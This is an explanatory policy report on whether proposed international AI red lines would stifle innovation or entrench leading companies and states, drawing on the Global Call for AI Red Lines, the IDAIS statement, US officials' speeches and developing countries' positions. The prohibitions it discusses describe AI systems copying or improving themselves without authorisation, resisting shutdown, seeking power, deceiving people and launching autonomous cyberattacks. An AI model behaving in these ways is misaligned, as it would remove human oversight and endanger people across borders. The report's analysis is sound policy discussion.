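# Objections that international AI red lines would hold back innovation or entrench the leading powers

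## What the proposed red lines would prohibit and what the objectors say

International AI red lines are proposed bans on a small number of AI behaviours and uses, which governments would agree on and apply in every country. Candidates include systems that copy themselves without permission, that nobody can shut down, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction. In 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that governments ban "unallowable behaviors" such as self-replication and breaking into other people's computers. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted offending systems taken off the market immediately and their developers fined 10 per cent of annual revenue. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete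 News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

Critics object that red lines would prevent or delay useful AI products and research (the innovation objection) and would protect the firms or states that are now ahead (the entrenchment objection). Proponents answer that the lines forbid almost nothing that useful AI needs (the narrowness reply). They add that every country would suffer if people could no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system (loss of control), so every country gains from preventing it (the shared-exposure reply).

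### Prohibitions, licences and tests

The best-known proposal comes from a civil-society campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The FAQ on its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This absolute prohibition sets red lines apart from most other rules. A safety test by itself only produces a measurement, and a licence allows an activity to those who meet its conditions. General regulation, such as a duty to document a product or report accidents, imposes requirements on a whole class of products but leaves them on sale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the red-line approach to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, not just management.

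Much recent diplomacy on AI seeks oversight rather than bans. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and possibly a new UN institution. Their statement, which Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes, bans no behaviour or use. The campaign's FAQ cites two company commitments as precedents, but adequate safeguards would lift the restrictions in both. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and OpenAI's framework halts development above a critical level of cyber ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

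The categories also overlap in enforcement. The campaign's organisers suggest that states license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations severely, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance. A ban on a few behaviours could therefore come with licensing for every advanced model, including those nowhere near a red line, so objections to licensing do apply to the proposal.

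Red lines can also be divided into use lines, which restrict what people may do with an AI system, and behaviour lines, which restrict what the system itself does or can do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance as an example. A use line would forbid anyone from deploying a system to monitor public streets, even if the system were able to do so. A behaviour line would require the developer to build the system so that it refuses to monitor the street, even when its owner asks for help with home security.

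Whether a red line prohibits a capability or a use affects who bears the burden and when. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a regulator can test a capability before release but can enforce a use line only after someone has misused the system. They examined the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) and found 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

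### The Global Call and its candidate lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They say the lines should build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds.

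More than 200 people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The campaign now has over 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations as signatories, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter). The list gives only ambiguous support to the entrenchment objection. Senior staff of leading laboratories might sign because the lines would protect their employers, or because they fear the technology. A wish to protect the leading laboratories would not easily explain Z.ai's signature.

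The campaign's deadline will probably be missed. A special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended on 23 November 2026 with a political appeal but no agreement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at the summit to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even that broader framework would come almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

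The Call does not name specific red lines. The organisers say in their FAQ that they do not focus on endorsing particular lines because scientists and diplomats have to settle the definitions together. This allowed people with different priorities to sign it. It also means that nobody can measure the burden the red lines would impose, since there is no binding text. The FAQ does list examples, which can be examined.

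Six of those examples are use lines, which cover nuclear launch decisions, killing without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, AI that passes for a human without disclosure, the sexual abuse and manipulation of children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts. Four are behaviour lines. The innovation objection applies mainly to these, because they affect how developers build and release general-purpose models.

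Several of the campaign's examples have an older source. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and Western countries, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. Three of its five lines correspond to the campaign's examples. The termination line goes back to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018.

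| Subject | The campaign's FAQ would forbid | IDAIS would forbid | Terms left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Developing or deploying systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization | Any system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, where building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts | "Significantly"; what counts as authorization |
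| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them | No counterpart | "Immediately"; "meaningful" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design such weapons, or violate those conventions | How much help counts |
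| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of offensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Any system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | "Uncontrolled" |

Small differences of wording change what a developer could lawfully do. The campaign's cyber line forbids an uncontrolled release, so a company could still build an offensive agent and lend it to vetted defenders of a power grid. The IDAIS Beijing wording says no system should have the ability at all, so the same agent would be unlawful even in the laboratory. The campaign says its line should cover at least mass credential theft that novices could carry out with AI help, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. On weapons, the campaign's wording is broader,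 since much ordinary chemistry "facilitates" weapons development to some degree, while the Beijing wording applies only to a substantial increase in weapons capability.

The red line on self-replication could be read as covering any system able to copy itself if it ignored its instructions, including many capable software agents, or only systems that would do so without a human's approval. The second reading would leave automated AI research lawful as long as people authorize it, but it does not settle whether a single approval can cover a month of unattended work. This matters because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at the Athens Roundtable, a closed meeting in London in December 2025, concluded that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary for that reason.

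Two of the Beijing lines, on power-seeking and deception, have no direct counterpart among the campaign's four. Power-seeking in particular is hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines* gives the example of a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. It proposes setting one boundary where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

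Other proposals go well beyond those in the FAQ. Some of the 76 experts in London discussed an outright ban on models that update their own parameters as they run, a bar on advanced models' access to large cloud-computing or financial services, and technical guardrails against generating any molecular structure or protein sequence that could serve as a weapon. The Future Society stresses that these ideas did not have full consensus. If applied literally, they would affect drug design and many commercial systems that learn continuously from new data, so the reply that red lines are narrow does not hold for every proposed red line.

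### Three claims and two replies

The innovation objection is that red lines would block useful work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers that covered, among other topics, red lines on AI that automates AI research. One participant thought that lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development" and that lines set too late would be useless. Another suspected that automated research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have sacrificed progress without any benefit. A participant from a non-profit thought red lines were hard to define because the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it relates to the danger. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid limits. The sample was not random, and the participants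 described expected losses, not observed ones. Their answers do show how a red line could block useful work, since a threshold that is a poor proxy for danger forbids harmless systems along with harmful ones.

The entrenchment objection makes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that large or closed firms would gain. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost of audits and licences more easily than a start-up can. A developer of closed models, which customers reach only through its own service, can also switch a model off or choose who uses it, while a developer of open-weight models cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Rules on termination and uncontrolled release could therefore be easy for closed developers to follow and close to impossible for open-weight developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic,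 Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in a French initiative in November 2026, which fits this suspicion. But CeSIA complained that the document is too weak, and firms may sign a weak pledge whether or not a strong one would favour them.

The remaining claim is that red lines would let leading states keep their lead. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. A treaty would fix their advantage if it let those two keep what they had built and barred everyone else from building the equivalent, an arrangement called grandfathering. Parts of the IDAIS Beijing statement could worry latecomer states, which have no frontier developer of their own. The statement would make access to global markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit, and would limit the spread of the most dangerous technologies while sharing AI's benefits broadly. At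 Bridgetown, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley called for all countries to be able to develop, try out and use AI as they choose, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Leading states have the opposite worry, that a limit would make them lose their advantage, and the United States government rejects global governance of AI altogether. The same treaty cannot both preserve the American lead and end it, so the two complaints cannot both be right about it.

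Russell defended the red lines as narrow at the campaign's launch. In *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, he argues that countries can use AI for economic development without building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) that nobody knows how to control. He called the supposed choice between giving up medical diagnosis and accepting a dangerous AGI "nonsense". This is persuasive about medical diagnosis but less so for the companies, which he says "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". That is a large concession for the several companies that exist to build AGI.

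The burden of proof is a harder problem for the reply, because how narrow the red lines are depends as much on the standard of proof as on the list of forbidden behaviours. Both IDAIS and the OECD website's essay want developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross a line. For many systems based on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that "probably they cannot" and recommends that the developers return to the design stage. If regulators insisted on that standard now, a rule against four behaviours could take much of current AI off the market.

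The shared-exposure reply, made by the campaign's organisers, is that a runaway system or an engineered pandemic would cross borders, so rival governments have a common interest in preventing one. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as saying that states that cannot agree on what to do with AI can at least agree on what it must never do. If the organisers are right about the shared danger, each state gains from a treaty, though not necessarily equally. A latecomer could be safer under a red line and still fall further behind. Mottley's position in Bridgetown reflected both concerns. She asked for room to build and also wanted a power to switch off any AI system that Barbados buys, Berliner Zeitung reports.

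### What evidence would settle the claims

The claim that red lines would prevent useful work would be stronger if a valuable product or line of research needed the forbidden behaviour and had no workable substitute. One example would be a medicine that could be discovered only by an AI system that no one could stop. Products that developers withdrew because they could not prove compliance would also support the claim. Evidence that valuable systems work as well within the red lines, or that inventors soon found replacements after earlier bans, would count against it.

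The claim about firms depends on whether costs fall more heavily on small developers and whether the market becomes more concentrated after a comparable rule. If the duties begin only at a measured level of capability that just a handful of companies reach, most small firms would bear no direct cost and that part of the claim would fail. The part about open-weight models depends on whether it is technically possible to make a downloadable model that stays within the red lines after strangers have altered it.

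The claim that red lines would entrench the leading states depends on treaty texts and on what happened under those treaties. Grandfathering clauses, or inspections that only latecomers must accept, would support the claim. It would be weaker if the same prohibition bound every state, because the states nearest the line would then give up the most. If the leaders stayed ahead under a past treaty, that is little evidence for the claim unless there is reason to think others would have caught up without the treaty.

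The most plentiful evidence comes from studies of regulation in general, which apply only partly to red lines. A red line has three costs: the value of the forbidden activity, the expense of proving compliance, and the value of lawful work that developers avoid because it is too close to the boundary. General regulation mostly imposes paperwork and delay, so studies of it can help estimate the expense of proving compliance but are almost no help in estimating the value of an activity that the regulation never banned. Findings that data-protection law or product licensing hurt small firms therefore apply to red lines only to the extent that red lines require similar audits and licences.

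Existing AI prohibitions are also an imperfect guide, since most are use lines. Schwab and colleagues mapped prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions, excluding military and national-security rules, and found only one concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. No prohibition in their data specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The disputed behaviour lines have almost no direct legal record, and most of the available evidence comes from analogies with other technologies, from experiments and from what AI companies have already given up voluntarily.

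## The American case against international limits, from Paris 2025 to New York 2026

American officials set out their case against international limits on AI in five speeches between February 2025 and September 2026. Vice President JD Vance gave one in Paris, and President Donald Trump gave one at the UN General Assembly. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the other three. The speeches contain both the innovation and entrenchment objections. They also rely on an argument about competition with China, which is in tension with the entrenchment objection because its purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

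### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris was part of a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

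He said that overregulation deters the people who take risks on new technology and could kill the industry just as it takes off. As evidence, he cited an estimate that the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028. Over half of it would probably go to the United States, he said, and he credited this to light regulation. But he also said that the country has every component AI needs, from chip design to algorithms, so it is impossible to tell from the investment figure how much of the American lead comes from light regulation.

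On entrenchment, Vance cited the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which he said burdens smaller firms with endless legal costs and leads some to block European users. He said the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those already ahead in the market, so governments should ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. That question is sensible, but the answer doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, since a rule that a company favours out of self-interest may still prevent a disaster. The GDPR is also a loose comparison, since few firms build systems that come near a red line.

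Vance accepted some limits. He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He therefore considered some capabilities too dangerous for certain states to have, and wanted the United States and its allies to keep those states from getting them. For the states denied these capabilities, such controls are closer to grandfathering than to a red line that binds everyone.

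Vance also asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it. He closed by acknowledging that safety concerns remain, but said governments should now focus on the opportunity, according to an unofficial transcript (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He proposed nothing that would bind American developers, and in later speeches the administration rejected international controls outright.

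The United States refused to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. Britain did not sign either, but for a nearly opposite reason. Its government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The two refusals were therefore not a joint stand against international limits. The statement was also non-binding and banned nothing, so the United States rejected a much weaker text than a treaty on red lines.

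### The investors' version

Much of Vance's argument had appeared two years earlier in essays by Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen borrowed an old account of American alcohol prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers profited from it. He cast the chief executives of AI companies as the bootleggers, arguing that they would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, safe from start-ups and open-source software. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to be free to build as fast as they could, and he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

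*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) added a moral argument. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would let people die whom AI could have saved, and he called such deaths a form of murder. The argument also depends on how many people AI might kill. He had already put that number near zero for runaway AI, because he considered it a category error to think that software could decide to kill people. Someone who thinks the danger is real can use the same reasoning to argue for a ban, so the disagreement is about the size of the risk. Andreessen's firm also invests in start-ups that would gain from lighter rules, which makes him an interested party by his own test. The firm calls such companies "little tech", a term Vance used in Paris.

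In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI developer Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of the technology. Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a Californian law that exempted firms with annual revenue under $500 million. The exemption weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to impose costs directly on small rivals. The dispute was also about transparency duties in American states, which are very different from an international ban on self-replicating systems.

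By 2026 American officials had adopted the investors' vocabulary. Kratsios told the Security Council that September that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Under this principle, people may build and sell a technology without first getting a regulator's approval. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* had praised the Paris speech in the same terms. Proposals to make developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within red lines conflict with the principle. A red line alone does not necessarily conflict with it, since criminal law already forbids certain acts without requiring prior approval for everything else.

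### From the Security Council to New Delhi

Kratsios first addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call's launch. Earlier in the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had told the Council that he and about 200 others supported international red lines. Kratsios did not address the proposal, but he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

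He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he said were blocking progress. The argument about tyranny applies better to enforcement than to the prohibitions themselves. A strong inspectorate like the one the campaign's organisers favour would concentrate power to some degree. But the campaign's examples include bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, the uses of AI a tyrant would most want.

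Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity". If that is the aim, the administration objects to entrenchment only when someone else benefits. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* pointed out that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a self-replicating cyberweapon, or from a pandemic that someone abroad caused with AI's help. This shared-exposure reply identifies a gap in the speech, since an American statute cannot stop a laboratory in another country, but it leaves open whether a treaty could.

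At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios raised the innovation objection and both parts of the entrenchment objection. He said that focusing on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". He also warned that fear could leave AI unused, as it had nuclear power (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

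The rest of the speech gives little support to the claim about developing countries. Kratsios said they were adopting AI more slowly because they lacked finance and technical skill, two barriers that richer countries do not face. Neither barrier comes from safety policy. To address them, he announced development loans, a World Bank fund and a new branch of the Peace Corps that would send technically trained volunteers abroad.

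His one example of a restriction that held countries back was the previous administration's "diffusion framework," which limited exports of AI technology and, he said, put partners such as India in a second tier until Trump repealed it. But the United States wrote that rule alone. The example shows that a leading power can use controls on AI to rank other countries. That gives latecomers reason to read any treaty closely, though it hardly supports letting the leading power set the controls by itself.

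Kratsios offered American technology. A White House release, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), paired the rejection of global governance with "real AI sovereignty", which Kratsios said meant buying the best available chips, data centres and models while domestic companies develop their own. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. Buyers would own the infrastructure and could adapt open-source models to their languages, so the offer could help them considerably. But they would still depend on American suppliers for the next generation of chips, and the offer does nothing to close the gap at the frontier.

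Kratsios favoured rules for particular uses and sectors, and national laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property. A national red line on uses of AI could fit within that programme, but a red line on the behaviour of general-purpose models would not fit easily, and an international one would not fit at all.

### New York, September 2026

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". He said whoever wins in AI wins, that his country was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not "stifle growth" of something that might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. MeriTalk reports that he also mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) summarised the message as a promise to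 keep racing for undisputed leadership.

Trump relied on existing law enforcement for safety. In a passage that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces, he said the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and "rein things in" if necessary. Prosecutors can deter people from using AI to commit crimes, but they can do much less about a system that no one can shut down, because they act after the damage and need a defendant.

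Kratsios spoke to the Security Council the next day. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios said that discussion must not "drift towards global governance" and that there was no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with new global structures, as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports. China took the opposite position on global governance. Earlier in the session, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged international cooperation and said that no single nation should dominate AI. By Vance's test, this might count as incumbents asking for protection, but they were also arguing against their own country's dominance.

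The American position had shifted slightly in one respect. In 2025 Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. In 2026 he told the Council that the government was working with frontier developers to test new capabilities and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. He was now claiming that his government could handle the dangers itself, which is easier to defend than saying there are none but covers only the developers within its reach. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

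No speaker argued against a specific red line in any of the five speeches. Vance objected to excessive regulation in general, and Trump to a global scheme of control. Kratsios objected to international bodies, to a preoccupation with speculative risk and, in 2026, to a pause. No one said that American companies need to build systems that copy themselves without permission, or that a ban on helping terrorists make pathogens would cost the economy anything. The speeches therefore don't address the reply that red lines are narrow. They are better evidence that the United States would refuse an international inspectorate than that any particular prohibition would do harm.

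### The competitiveness argument

The argument about China assumes that a lead in AI gives a country a decisive advantage, that an international limit slows the countries that obey it, and that rivals would break the limit in secret. If all three assumptions are true, a country that signs a treaty on red lines loses its lead to a less scrupulous competitor.

A simple inequality shows what else the argument needs. Suppose that obeying the treaty costs a country C in lost products and research. Let q be the added chance that a rival cheats and overtakes it, L the loss if that happens, r the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and H the harm the catastrophe would do. The country is worse off with the treaty only if

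C + qL > rH.

Trump's claim that the winner takes everything implies that L is very large, and his mockery of the warnings implies that rH is very small. Proponents of red lines think rH is high. Someone could accept all three premises about China and still favour a treaty if it removed a large enough danger.

**A lead matters.** AI could plausibly bring military and economic advantages, but the speeches assert that the winner takes all without arguing for it. If the United States is far ahead, as Trump says, it has room for some delay, though a limit is riskier if the margin is thin. Proponents reply that a lead in building systems nobody can control would endanger the leader first. Nonzero adds that a race to superintelligence gives the country in second place a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme, by force if necessary, as the finish approaches. That incentive grows as the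 prize becomes more decisive, so the winner-takes-all premise also counts against racing. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) criticises the national-security framing because a government that treats technological primacy this way can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. The argument would then rule out every limit, however minor its drawbacks.

One objection is that limits bind only those who comply. This is clearly true of rules that one country adopts alone. The R Street Institute warned that if excessive regulation held back American companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap. But a treaty would bind China too, so the worry about acting alone is partly a reason to seek a treaty. Kratsios said in New Delhi that American companies recognise the "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rival countries' supposed breakthroughs.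 If competitors do advance largely by copying American work, slower American progress would slow them as well.

How much a compliant country gives up depends on what the red line forbids. The United States gains no advantage over China when an American chatbot helps a stranger design a pathogen. It might give up a great deal if the red line on self-improvement stopped its companies from automating AI research while Chinese companies carried on. Governments also value offensive cyber capability, and they would give up more of it if the wording forbade even possession.

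The premise that rivals will defect is, for now, the best supported of the three. A country can hide software more easily than a missile silo, and copy it in minutes. Bengio acknowledged at the Security Council in 2025 that countries that do not trust one another need agreements they can verify, and that researchers are still working on the software and hardware to do it. The premise assumes, however, that the rival wants to cheat. A government that believes it could lose control of a self-replicating system has its own reasons not to build one, even without inspections, but it has no such reason to give up an effective cyberweapon that it can control. The competitiveness argument is therefore strongest against limits on offensive cyber systems and automated AI research, and weak against limits on assistance with biological weapons or on systems that cannot be shut down.

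### Agreements the administration has sought

The administration has proposed or joined arrangements that fit badly with its speeches. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralized control at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that every country could trust. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Trump was proposing to verify an absolute international prohibition in a field where cheating is easy to hide, which undercuts the view that such prohibitions are futile because rivals defect. His proposal used AI to do the checking and put no limit on what developers may build, so it does not amount to support for AI red lines. It does share part of its purpose with the campaign's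 red line on weapons of mass destruction, which would forbid AI systems that violate the same convention.

A year later the United States reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported the agreement to hold talks, which followed a meeting between Trump and Xi and came days after the speeches in New York. A channel for incidents bans nothing, but it rests on the premise that an AI accident in one country can matter to the other, which is the core of the shared-exposure reply. Latecomer states may worry more about the form of the deal than its content, because if the two leading powers work out the rules between themselves, everyone else has less say than in the UN forums that Washington rejects.

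On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It is consistent with the rejection of global governance, because it is American and prohibits no behaviour. It fits less well with the claim that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, all of which can easily pay for auditors. If customers or insurers came to expect the same measures from every company, the cost would burden smaller ones most. Vance's question about whom a safety rule benefits applies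 to this accord at least as much as to a treaty.

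## What developing countries and China have said and how they voted

Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a focus on AI safety isolates developing countries, but most of their governments describe their problem differently. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The count comes from Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who presided over the debate.

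Developing countries and China make three kinds of complaint, each of which calls for a different remedy. Many governments say they have no part in writing the rules, and many also say they cannot get the chips, models and finance they need. Very few say that prohibitions would themselves lock in the current ranking of countries, although only this complaint counts directly against red lines.

### Who writes the rules

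At the Security Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Neither was asking for weaker rules, and Briceño expected AI to widen access to knowledge and improve public services if governments managed it well.

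The complaint has a factual basis. According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer countries, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. The complaint also applies to some of the proposed red lines, since the Beijing statement of 2024 came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. But a conference in which every state had a vote could adopt the same prohibitions, and the complaint would then be much weaker.

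Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, blamed companies more than governments. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he told the General Assembly that a handful of technology firms were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. He said it would be "an unforgivable historical omission" to leave big technology companies and AI unregulated. Vance had argued in Paris that regulation protects the incumbents, but Lula saw the same concentration of power as a reason for governments to regulate.

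The UN has since opened a forum to every member state, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The co-chair from El Salvador, Ambassador López, said that countries need skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions, as well as a place in the room, to take part effectively.

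### Chips, models and money

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, focused on access to technology when he addressed the Security Council in September 2026. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reported. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive circles that force states to take sides harm smaller countries' development. He wanted more cooperation and open-source software.

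Fu objected to restrictions on who may buy or use AI, which can exist without any limit on what AI may do. He did not object to regulation, and called for better regulatory frameworks and emergency response, for people to keep the final decision over military AI, and for an early global framework with the UN as the main channel.

Fu's defence of small countries may be sincere, but China also has its own reasons for making this case. It is behind the United States in AI, which restricts its access to advanced chips, but ahead of almost everyone else. If every country could choose its suppliers freely, China could catch up more easily, and Chinese developers of open-weight models would gain users abroad. In Xinhua's account, Fu named no civilian AI capability that China itself would give up.

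India has asked for both common standards and wider access. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective efforts on governance and wanted AI's benefits to reach regions where "capacities are most lacking". *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, quotes the speech. The Indian diplomat Sibi George repeated the position at the Security Council and said that standards should also promote innovation (*UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, 2025). India therefore shares some of the innovation objection but, unlike Kratsios, does not reject international rules.

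Lack of money and infrastructure already puts developing countries at a disadvantage. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), another South Centre paper, warns that they risk being "locked into a dependent role" as suppliers of data and cheap labour while the financial returns go elsewhere. It cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. Closing that gap by 2030 would cost between $2.6 trillion and $2.8 trillion. Tajikistan's delegate listed similar shortages of finance, data and skilled people in a speech that the United Nations transcribed.

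None of these shortages comes from a prohibition on AI, and neither do the barriers Kratsios listed in New Delhi. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without authorization would not affect any of those conditions. A treaty could still worsen the skills shortage if it required each country to maintain its own inspectors and testing laboratories, because these would need the same few specialists.

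Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to submit plans for a global fund to address the shortage by paying for skills, data and affordable computing power. A government that cares mainly about access would gain more from such a fund than from blocking a red line.

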